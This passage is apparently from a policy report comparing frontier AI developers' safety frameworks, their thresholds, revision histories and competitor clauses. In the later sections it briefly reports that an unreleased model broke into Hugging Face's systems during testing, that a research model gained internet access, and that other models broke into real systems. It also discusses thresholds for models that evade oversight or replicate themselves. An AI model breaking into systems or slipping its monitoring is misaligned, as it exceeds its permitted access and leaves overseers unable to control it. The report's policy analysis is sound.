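times in a year. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a generation's worth of improvement in one-fifth of the time that it took in 2024. If that pace lasted a full year, the same illustrative figures would give

$$9^5 = 59{,}049$$

times. The two companies may have different real rates of progress, but on any plausible figures OpenAI's test is far harder to meet. OpenAI also requires the faster pace to last for several months.

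*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, the figures in Anthropic's private risk report of August 2026 imply an acceleration of 1.97 times. This is just under the doubling in Anthropic's threshold and well under half the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed its threshold at that point. Anthropic decided in November that it had, based on what it expected of future models. Its policy permits this because the threshold covers an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

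The baselines for these tests do not match either. OpenAI compares the pace of progress with that of 2024. Anthropic compares it with both the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Anthropic also requires that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and that further acceleration seems likely. Google DeepMind requires only that a model has contributed to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without saying how much is substantial.

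OpenAI's High threshold measures how much a model helps researchers rather than how fast AI progresses. A model reaches it if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. If AI doubled researchers' output while growth in computing power slowed, models might improve no faster than before. A model could then reach OpenAI's High threshold but would not meet Anthropic's speed test, because Anthropic rules out crossing it when overall progress is constant or slowing. The company admits that the threshold has been hard to turn into something measurable.

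Anthropic and Google DeepMind both recommend that the industry adopt security at about RAND's level 4 for models that can replace a research team. Google DeepMind recommends level 3 when AI has only accelerated progress. Anthropic treats a doubling of progress as the same threshold as full replacement, so it would ask for the higher level of security earlier than Google DeepMind.

### Misalignment and manipulation

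Thresholds for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, are harder to compare. Anthropic's depends partly on use, and applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Google DeepMind's depends on the model's abilities, and applies when a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out significant harm to human control. A moderately capable model could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold because of how it is used, while a more capable model could cross Google DeepMind's without being used at all. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats the deliberate undermining of safeguards as a subject for research and sets no threshold for it.

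Only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation. It covers models that can substantially and systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. The company calls the threshold exploratory because the research is young. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no equivalent, but its separate document on legal requirements discusses harmful manipulation and loss of control. Comparing only the voluntary frameworks would therefore overstate the difference between the two companies.

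### Outliers

Magic and xAI use numerical tests, which are far more concrete than most thresholds. Magic, a small company that builds AI for programming, promised in 2024 to introduce a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities once its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public benchmark of programming problems. Magic uses the benchmark, which does not measure the ability to build weapons or attack networks, as an easy first check for whether a model may be capable enough to need more demanding tests.

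In its August 2025 framework, xAI set a limit that a model with safeguards must answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions, such as questions about making weapons. It also set a limit on dishonesty, of less than half of the cases on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure.

These limits measure the model's behaviour once safeguards are in place. A capability threshold, by contrast, depends on what the model could do without them. Under xAI's first limit, a model that knows little biology and one that could guide a novice to a weapon are equally acceptable if they refuse equally often. The rate also needs care, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, an attacker who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

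$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

A 5% limit is less strict than it looks, even though real attempts are not independent and a single answer may be of little use.

None of the other companies among the twelve seems to have adopted Magic's or xAI's numbers. This is mild evidence against the idea that developers copy whatever is available, since a number is the easiest part of a framework to copy. But it fits the theory that organisations imitate those they see as successful in their field, because neither Magic nor xAI led the field in safety policy.

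Cohere is an outlier in the risks it covers. It sells AI models mainly to businesses, and its framework concentrates on harms such as malicious software, insecure code and discriminatory results. A company might well arrive at this list by looking carefully at its own customers and products. If the other eleven had all started from their own products, their lists would probably vary more than they do.

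Microsoft's 2025 framework is much closer to the group. It tracks weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy, including the automation of AI research, and grades each from low to critical. Meta and OpenAI also use "high" and "critical". The shared labels are poor evidence of copying, because security engineers have long used the same words to grade software flaws.

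No company from mainland China is among METR's twelve. In July 2025, however, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that trains its own models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* as guidance for developers. It sets "red lines" for intolerable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings, so the basic design has spread well beyond American companies. The framework covers biological threats, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, a list that resembles Google DeepMind's more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

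### What the systematic comparisons found

METR looked for elements that the twelve policies share, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on release, and conditions for halting development. It quoted each company's passages on them. By its count, eleven of the policies cover biological weapons, but only six cover automated AI research: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon.

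METR's method is well suited to showing that the frameworks share a structure, but less suited to judging how similar they are overall, because METR was looking for common elements and counted a policy as having one however weak the passage was. Two companies can both have a cyber threshold and disagree, for almost every model, about whether the model crosses it. The counts also describe the policies as of December 2025. Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has mostly replaced lists of required protections with a description of the argument a developer should be able to make, which makes its safeguards harder to compare with other companies'.

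At least some of the common structure comes from reading other companies' documents. Google DeepMind says a "broader conversation" informed its framework, and it cites the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with work by METR, the British government and the Frontier Model Forum. It then lists the core components of such frameworks, including capability levels, ways to detect them, and plans for safeguards. Google DeepMind borrows this format openly, but it does not say that it took the level of any threshold from a rival.

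In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored the quality of the twelve frameworks instead of counting their elements. They used 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%.

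Companies have left many of one another's useful ideas uncopied, including ideas that were already public. Even the highest-scoring company would gain 17 percentage points, rising from 35% to 52%, by adopting its peers' best practices. If the companies had all copied one another completely, combining their best practices would gain nothing.

The opposite extreme is also instructive. Suppose that each criterion were simply met or not met, and that every company met a random 20% of them. The chance that at least one of twelve companies met a given criterion would be

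$$1 - 0.8^{12} \approx 0.93$$

so the combined score would be about 93%. The actual 52% is much lower, which means that the companies tend to do well and badly on the same criteria. But this overlap does not have to come from copying. Some criteria are cheap to meet and others are expensive or technically difficult, so companies working alone would also cluster on the easy ones. Hardly any company sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk, for example. A company might avoid that because its rivals do, because the evidence is too thin, or because its lawyers advise against putting a number on acceptable deaths.

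### Whether agreement follows the evidence

Thresholds should agree most where evidence is strongest if developers set them through separate analysis, and where evidence is weakest if developers copy each other when they are uncertain. The pattern across domains fits neither prediction well.

Cybersecurity probably has the best evidence, because developers can test models on real software and practice networks without hurting anyone. Yet one of the three companies has no cybersecurity threshold, another requires substantial automation, and the third bases its threshold on expected harm. In AI research, where even the right measure is disputed, one threshold is twice the baseline speed and another is five times. The thresholds are most similar in biology, where developers can test parts of the process but cannot let novices make real weapons.

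Part of the explanation may be that to set a threshold, a developer needs to judge how much harm would follow from a model's abilities, as well as having evidence of what those abilities are. The harm is fairly clear for a pandemic agent, since a single success could kill a great many people. Cyberattacks range from trivial to disastrous, and defenders can use AI too, so equally well-informed companies could choose different thresholds. On this account, the companies' biology thresholds look similar because the worst case is easy to agree on. The long public debate about AI and bioweapons, which all the companies followed, could also have made these thresholds similar.

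Anthropic and OpenAI both refer to people with a basic technical background. One may have borrowed the phrase from the other, or both may have taken it from an earlier document, and the current wording doesn't show which. Copying is also harder to detect when the copied idea is reworded. A company could adopt a rival's judgement that novices are the people to worry about, but describe them by their resources instead of their education.

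Similar wording can also hide disagreement. "Meaningful" help to a novice might mean a 20% better chance of success at one company and a tenfold better chance at another. As long as neither publishes a figure, the two companies could apply nearly identical wording to the same model and reach opposite decisions.

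## The order in which developers revised their frameworks

Earlier editions of the frameworks show which company published an idea first, but the current wording doesn't show which company borrowed from which. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised their policies. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine editions from Anthropic alone.

| Date | Company and edition | Main content or changes |
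|---|---|---|
| Sep 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | First framework |
| Dec 2023 | OpenAI beta | Thresholds for cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and autonomy |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1.0 | Thresholds for biology, cyberattacks, autonomy and AI research |
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Weaker role for autonomous replication, new threshold for AI research, new reports |
| Feb 2025 | Meta, first edition | Criteria for choosing which dangers to track |
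| Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | No autonomy threshold, new section on deceptive AI |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Two thresholds for AI research, new weapons threshold for state programmes |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Separate threshold for AI research; no thresholds for persuasion, replication or nuclear weapons |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Narrower security standard |
| Sep 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | New threshold for manipulation |
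| Feb 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | No implied promise to pause, one threshold for AI research |
| Apr 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Current edition |
| Apr–Jul 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4 | New wording for AI research and novel weapons |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI | Announcement of a rewrite |

In its announcement of version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) counts it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight. Anthropic's policy may not have been their only template. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) recognises others for publishing responsible scaling policies, but it links those words to METR's proposal rather than Anthropic's policy.

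OpenAI was the first to define a threshold in terms of people with basic technical training. In December 2023 it set its High threshold at help that would let anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, create a known threat. Anthropic's October 2024 edition referred to people with "basic technical backgrounds", and in April 2025 OpenAI replaced its own phrase with "a basic relevant technical background". So OpenAI's wording moved towards Anthropic's, although Anthropic may have taken the underlying idea from OpenAI.

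The change may matter slightly in practice. Someone with a technical background probably knows more than someone who has taken one introductory course, so a weaker model could give them the rest of the help they need. If OpenAI did take the phrase from Anthropic, it made its own threshold a little easier to reach by doing so. But the wording is ordinary enough that OpenAI could have chosen it independently.

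### Autonomous replication

Autonomous replication is an AI system's ability to acquire money or computing power and keep copies of itself running without human help. All three companies began with a threshold for this ability but had abandoned or demoted that threshold by April 2025.

Anthropic was the first to revise its framework. Until October 2024, a model that could replicate itself would have triggered stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 of the framework turned that threshold into a checkpoint, which prompts further testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic explains that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but had since concluded that replication at the level it first considered did not call for the stronger safeguards.

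Google DeepMind left the autonomy threshold out of its second edition, about four months after Anthropic's change. OpenAI followed six months after Anthropic. Its beta had treated a model as Critical if it could profitably survive and replicate "in the wild" with minimal instruction. In version 2, OpenAI moved replication to its research categories, which cover dangers it studies without setting a threshold. It considered its threat models for replication too immature, but said it might track the danger again later.

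Three companies gave up the same threshold within half a year, which looks like herding. However, Anthropic and OpenAI gave different reasons. Anthropic had decided that the capability was less dangerous than it had assumed, while OpenAI thought it did not yet understand how the harm would occur. The difference is some evidence against copying, though a company that wanted to hide its copying would also have given a different reason.

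The original adoption looks more like herding than the retreat does. Anthropic described the threshold as provisional, yet two other companies published something similar within eight months, as one would expect if herding spreads weak early guesses. But the companies also had an earlier common source. METR, under a previous name, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 for this ability in early 2023, before any company had a framework, so OpenAI didn't need Anthropic's policy to get the idea.

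### Automated AI research

Anthropic was the last of the three developers to add a threshold for automated AI research. OpenAI's beta framework covered it in December 2023, under the heading of model autonomy. A model reached Critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for instance by finding and confirming a way to halve the computing power needed for the same result. Google DeepMind gave AI research its own heading in May 2024, and Anthropic added its threshold in October 2024.

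The order changes if one counts separate categories for AI research instead of the idea itself. OpenAI gave AI research its own category only in April 2025, six months after Anthropic's new threshold. Both descriptions are accurate, so which company led depends on what one counts.

The two companies' reasons are much closer here than they were for replication. Anthropic worried that rapid and unpredictable progress could outrun its ability to assess new risks. It also thought automated AI research might give early warning of automation in other fields. OpenAI worried about an acceleration that would be hard to track and could have severe, unpredictable consequences. But OpenAI had made much the same argument in its beta, which warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system improves itself and so becomes better at making further improvements. The beta came out before Anthropic's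 document, so OpenAI did not need to get the argument from that document.

In March 2025, Anthropic divided its threshold for automated research into two. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress. Fifteen days later, OpenAI published a similar pair, with a research assistant at the lower level and a superhuman researcher or a fivefold speed-up at the higher one. That left very little time for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to review a change based on Anthropic's document, and OpenAI had used two levels of concern about automated research since 2023.

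The companies then moved apart. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its entry-level researcher threshold and returned to a single threshold, with a working definition of a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes a further update to this threshold. OpenAI kept its two levels throughout. Developers that are herding should become more alike with each revision, but on this danger Anthropic revised repeatedly without getting closer to OpenAI.

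### Reports and testing

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy introduced a capability report on what a model can do and a safeguards report on whether the protections are good enough. OpenAI adopted the same two reports six months later and acknowledged the parallel. This is the clearest case of one company following another, but OpenAI already had a version of the capability report. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes it as a new name for the Preparedness Scorecard, which the company had introduced in 2023. OpenAI's main addition in 2025 was the separate safeguards report.

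OpenAI had a practical reason for adding a separate report on safeguards. It had planned to check safeguards by repeating its capability tests on the protected model, an approach it later called flawed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that a protected model will usually refuse a plain request for help with a weapon and so score low on the test, but users may still get the information by phrasing the request cleverly. A separate report can cover how hard the protections are to get around. OpenAI could therefore copy Anthropic's format while solving a problem it had found in its own method.

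The two companies moved in opposite directions on how often to test. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six because the shorter interval had pushed teams to put frequency ahead of quality. In April 2025, OpenAI put more emphasis on automated tests that could keep up with frequent releases, with slower expert studies to check them. Each company cited its own experience, and OpenAI evidently did not treat Anthropic's decision as a reason to slow down.

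Some revisions had no counterpart at other developers. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that biological misuse would require many people to have access to a model without safeguards, which was more likely to come from a widely shared method of bypassing them than from theft. It based this argument on a specific threat model and did not cite any rival's standard in support.

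### Dropped categories

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025. The beta version had set the Critical level at content that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, adding a threshold for manipulation.

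Anthropic's removal of nuclear and radiological weapons from its framework is a better candidate for copying. OpenAI had moved them to its research categories ten months earlier, in April 2025. It argued that building such weapons involves large physical obstacles, such as getting fissile material, and that nobody can study the danger fully without access to classified information. GovAI notes that Anthropic gave no reason for its change and suggests that the company may have come to think these risks unlikely to result in catastrophe. The sequence is consistent with Anthropic following OpenAI, but also with Anthropic agreeing with OpenAI's published argument or leaving its reasons out of a long change log. Google DeepMind still includes both kinds of weapon.

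Anthropic removed its references to cyber operations in the same edition, again without explanation. Earlier editions had listed cyber operations as a capability that Anthropic was still assessing, so it gave up a possible future threshold, not an existing one. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind followed. Within six months, cyberattacks had become OpenAI's main reason for rewriting its framework.

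### The end of Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's most consequential revision was version 3.0, in February 2026. It removed language, still present in version 2.2, that described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. That language implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not make a model safe enough.

The old commitment was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards in some circumstances if competitors lacked similar ones. Even so, GovAI's researchers thought the public had reasonably read it as binding, and that Anthropic had failed to correct the impression. They also pointed out that Anthropic left its existing safeguards in place and weakened only the promise of stronger ones later.

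Anthropic gave several reasons for the change besides its worry about pausing alone. Test results were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biological tests, but this did not prove that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible".

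A company that has to pause when a model crosses a threshold also has an incentive to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. GovAI saw some merit in Anthropic dropping a promise it might not have kept, but feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, particularly on pausing. It hoped they would instead copy the two additions in version 3.0, a regular report on the overall risk from the company's models and a public roadmap of safety goals.

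Version 3.0 is a useful test because a leading company had loosened a prominent commitment and published reasons that any rival could adopt. If developers mainly take their standards from each other, some rivals should then have loosened their own commitments.

Google DeepMind published its next edition seven weeks later. Its content mostly does not fit a reaction to Anthropic, although the timing would. Google DeepMind kept its thresholds for cyberattacks and manipulation, and Anthropic has no threshold for either. Both companies say some safeguards are best understood as recommendations to the whole industry, but Google DeepMind took that position in February 2025, a year before Anthropic.

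OpenAI did not publish a new edition of its Preparedness Framework in the nine months after version 3.0, which still contains the promise to halt development at the Critical threshold. In practice, meanwhile, OpenAI moved towards pausing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) reports that the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

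Anthropic then paused too. On 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. This is a smaller step than stopping training. The company's chief executive announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that sets out principles for legislation and Anthropic's voluntary steps towards them. Anthropic paused nine months after it removed its promise to do so, which shows that a change in a framework does not always mean a change in behaviour.

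By the end of November, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not loosened their frameworks as feared. This is evidence against herding, but it isn't very strong. Anthropic took ten months to drop nuclear weapons from its framework after OpenAI did, so a nine-month window would have missed that change. OpenAI also had alarming evidence about its own models during this period, which may have outweighed any temptation to follow Anthropic. OpenAI's rewritten framework will be a better test, because OpenAI will have to state in it what happens to the promise to halt.

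### OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026 and gave two reasons. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had also concluded on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so was not monitoring it.

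Both reasons come from OpenAI's own models, and the revision followed within weeks, as would be expected if OpenAI sets its policy by evidence. The planned changes fit the same explanation, since OpenAI wants the new framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training, when the failure occurred.

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it was still using the 2025 edition when Astra reached that level in September 2026. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

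Like Anthropic's risk reports, this documentation requires a company to argue that its models are safe enough. GovAI might count it as the kind of imitation it hoped for. But OpenAI presents it as a step towards safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power already use. Anthropic had drawn on the same tradition in October 2024. Both companies could have taken the idea from those industries, and 23 months would be a long delay if OpenAI had simply copied Anthropic.

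Axios reports that most of OpenAI's framework dates back to 2023. Some of the wording has barely changed since then, but the cyber threshold has. In 2023, a model could reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects". In 2025, OpenAI reduced the scope to many well-protected critical systems, which made the threshold easier to reach. OpenAI made this change more than a year before Astra reached the threshold, when Anthropic had no cyber threshold to imitate.

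After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also broken into real systems during testing. If Anthropic now adds a cyber threshold, it will look like a follower on any timeline of framework revisions, but it may be responding to its own incidents. It might have looked for those incidents only because OpenAI disclosed one.

### How much the order can prove

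OpenAI's 2025 revision probably combined copying, work already under way and a response to shared evidence. The company credited its own research, outside experts and the updated frameworks of other developers, but did not say which led to which change.

Short lags are also easy to get by chance, because Anthropic revises so often. Between September 2023 and the end of November 2026, a period of 38.4 months, there were three stretches in which Anthropic had published an edition within the previous six months. They lasted 6.0, 13.0 and 9.2 months. A rival that chose its publication date at random would land in one of them with probability

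$$\frac{6.0+13.0+9.2}{38.4}\approx 0.73$$

A rival that never read Anthropic's policy would therefore still seem to follow it within six months almost three times out of four.

There are also far fewer independent events than matching features. OpenAI demoted replication, gave AI research its own category and adopted paired reports, each six months after Anthropic made a similar change. If these were three separate decisions, and either company were equally likely to go first each time, the probability that Anthropic would lead on all three would be 1 in 8. But each company made all its changes in a single document, so whichever company published first would lead on all three. The probability that this would be Anthropic is 1 in 2.

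The three companies have produced only about five substantial revisions since their first editions: two from Anthropic, two from Google DeepMind and one from OpenAI. These are not fully independent, since Google DeepMind's second edition and Meta's first appeared within days of each other, shortly before the deadline that companies had accepted at Seoul. With so few revisions, no statistical test could distinguish copying from a common cause.

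Different developers were first to make different changes. Anthropic was first to demote replication and to introduce paired reports. OpenAI was first to write thresholds around novices and automated research, and to remove nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind was first to frame safeguards as recommendations to the industry. An information cascade that began with Anthropic's first edition would not produce this pattern. Companies could easily produce it by reading each other's documents and adopting what they find useful, or by working separately on the same problems.

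## Clauses that tie a developer's safeguards to its rivals' conduct

Some developers credit a rival's framework as a source. Several have also adopted competitor clauses, which make their safeguards depend on what rivals do.

### Acknowledged borrowing

In footnotes, OpenAI credits Anthropic for its paired reports and Meta for its criteria for choosing dangers. Both credits concern method, and OpenAI credits nobody for where it set a threshold or how strong it made a safeguard. In its announcement, OpenAI also thanked "industry peers" without saying who they were or what they contributed.

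OpenAI promises to reassess its separate document on legal requirements at least once a year and to consider new industry best practices each time, but it doesn't promise to adopt them.

Google DeepMind has updated its citations of Anthropic and OpenAI. In February 2025 it cited Anthropic's original 2023 announcement and OpenAI's general page on preparedness. By April 2026 it was citing Anthropic's running list of updates and the document Anthropic wrote to comply with California's SB 53, as well as OpenAI's 2025 revision.

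Anthropic does not name any rival's framework as a source in version 3.4 of its policy. According to GovAI, many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so most of the known borrowing is by others from Anthropic. But the lack of a credit is weak evidence that Anthropic worked independently. For instance, Anthropic set its threshold for people with basic technical backgrounds after OpenAI had set a similar one.

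Developers also have a reason to be more open about borrowing formats than about borrowing thresholds. A threshold is supposed to come from an analysis of risk, so a developer that admitted taking one from a rival would be admitting that it had skipped the analysis. The footnotes are good evidence that developers study one another closely, but they can't show whether anyone copied a threshold.

### The race to the top

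Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes being copied as part of the company's strategy. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", a company shows that a responsible practice is workable, and competition for staff, customers and good press then pushes its rivals to match it. In his most specific example, he asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

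A developer that adopts a rival's practice in order to hire people is imitating the rival but not quite herding, because it hasn't changed its mind about the danger. It would mostly copy what recruits can see and care about, such as a published policy, and would have less reason to copy the exact strength of a filter. The frameworks roughly fit this pattern, with similar formats and varying thresholds, but imitation under uncertainty would produce the same result.

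Amodei has an interest in this account, since it supports Anthropic's decision to build the technology at all. He names neither the practices nor the companies, so outsiders can't check his account. He also accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, and that the strategy works best for a leading company, whose lead speeds up the whole field. The incentive probably also fades with success, because once rivals have matched a practice, it no longer gives recruits a reason to choose Anthropic.

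### Anthropic's competitor clauses

| Developer and date | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer is at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other organisations do not adopt similar protocols | Google DeepMind may not adopt its own |
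| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's High or Critical model lacks comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, within limits |
| Anthropic, since 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all close rivals have strong safeguards | Anthropic must delay until its own are good enough |
| Anthropic, since 2026 | A rival has a better protection at a similar cost | Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it |
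| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Similar public models have few safeguards | Google DeepMind may count the added risk of its own model as low |

Anthropic's first clause was very narrow and would not have covered a rival that was merely ahead. GovAI quotes the 2023 wording, under which Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The example was a situation in which a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and AI would help to do so.

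The second version of the policy, in October 2024, had a much wider clause. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. The other developer did not have to be malicious, and no catastrophe had to be close. Anthropic promised that if it lowered its safeguards for this reason, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

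Version 3.0 reversed the default, as GovAI points out. Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals had weaker ones. Since February 2026 it has started from a lower level and promised to go higher in certain circumstances. The reversal also changes what happens when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. It previously had to keep its strong safeguards unless it had evidence that a rival was careless, but now it can stay at the lower level unless it has evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind.

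Anthropic sets out the circumstances in an appendix with three scenarios. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed to get one, unless it comes to believe it has lost its lead.

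Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. In that case it will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk. The remaining scenario applies to any model. If a competitor introduces a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

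These promises leave a large gap when the race is close and one competitor is careless. Suppose Anthropic has four close competitors, and for each there is an independent 80% chance that Anthropic can confirm strong safeguards. The chance that it can confirm them for all four is

$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41$$

so more often than not it would have no duty to delay. Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell which scenario applies. It also says that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. The scenarios became much less hypothetical in November 2026, when Anthropic decided that it had crossed the threshold for automated research.

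Rivals' conduct also affects how much security Anthropic recommends. For automated research, it would base security on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies inside such a regime would not need to guard against each other stealing their models. A developer could then reasonably relax some protections because its rivals had become more careful.

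### Marginal risk at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what is already possible, so its size depends on what the developer includes in the baseline. OpenAI uses different baselines for thresholds and safeguards. Its biological threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, regardless of what rivals have released since. But if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may require weaker safeguards for its own model, even though that model would still cross the threshold.

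OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It may then adjust its safeguards only if it judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers rivals when it makes ordinary decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient. It looks at the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds, and at public evidence of those companies' safeguards. The conditions above do not apply to these decisions, so a careless rival could influence OpenAI's judgement of what is sufficient without any announcement. OpenAI must still conclude that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk.

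Google DeepMind stated this dependence most bluntly in February 2025, when it said that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether" other organisations adopted similar ones. It dropped those words in September 2025 but kept the argument that its measures will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

The current edition is less sweeping but more practical. When Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers, among other factors, the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it considers its own release likely to add little risk. It doesn't list this factor for automated AI research. For both misuse and automated AI research, however, it may accept security below the recommended level if that security at least matches what other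 developers apply to similar models. It doesn't specify whether the comparison is with the best or the worst protected of those models.

Under its 2025 framework, Meta makes the comparison even earlier, when it classifies a model. A model belongs in the most dangerous category only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario. On a plain reading, a model that enables such a scenario would stay out of that category if a rival's model already enabled the same one.

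Anthropic published its wider version of the clause in October 2024, Google DeepMind followed in February 2025 and OpenAI in April 2025. This order could suggest copying, but the companies were also responding to the same growing number of competitors, and their clauses differ. As GovAI quotes it, Anthropic's 2024 wording does not include OpenAI's condition of staying more protective than the rival, so OpenAI would have added that limit itself if it borrowed the idea.

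### Whether anyone has used a clause

No developer appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause to loosen its safeguards. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others carry on without strong protections, had "not yet arisen". It had weakened its promises about future safeguards that February, but it did so by rewriting its policy rather than by using the 2024 clause. Any developer can rewrite its policy, so OpenAI's conditions restrain it only while it keeps them in its framework.

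OpenAI had a strong commercial motive to use its clause in August 2026, when the safeguards for Astra were delaying research at great cost. OpenAI slowed training, added monitoring, and announced no adjustment to match a rival. In September it rated the model Critical and required stronger safeguards. This is some evidence that the clause has not eroded OpenAI's standards. The evidence would be stronger if a rival had already released an equally capable model with weak protections, because only then could OpenAI have invoked the clause.

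The lack of announcements is more informative for some provisions than for others. OpenAI must announce any use of its marginal-risk clause. If Anthropic uses comparisons with competitors to justify going ahead when industry-wide risk is high, it must explain in its public risk reports how those comparisons affected its assessment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve the report if marginal risk plays a major role. Google DeepMind does not require such disclosure for its comparison with other models, so outsiders might never learn that a rival's weak safeguards had changed a decision.

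### How small allowances add up

Suppose every developer follows a rule that its release may add at most 10% to the risk already present. If the risk starts at $R_0$, then after $n$ releases it can reach

$$R_n = R_0 \times 1.1^n$$

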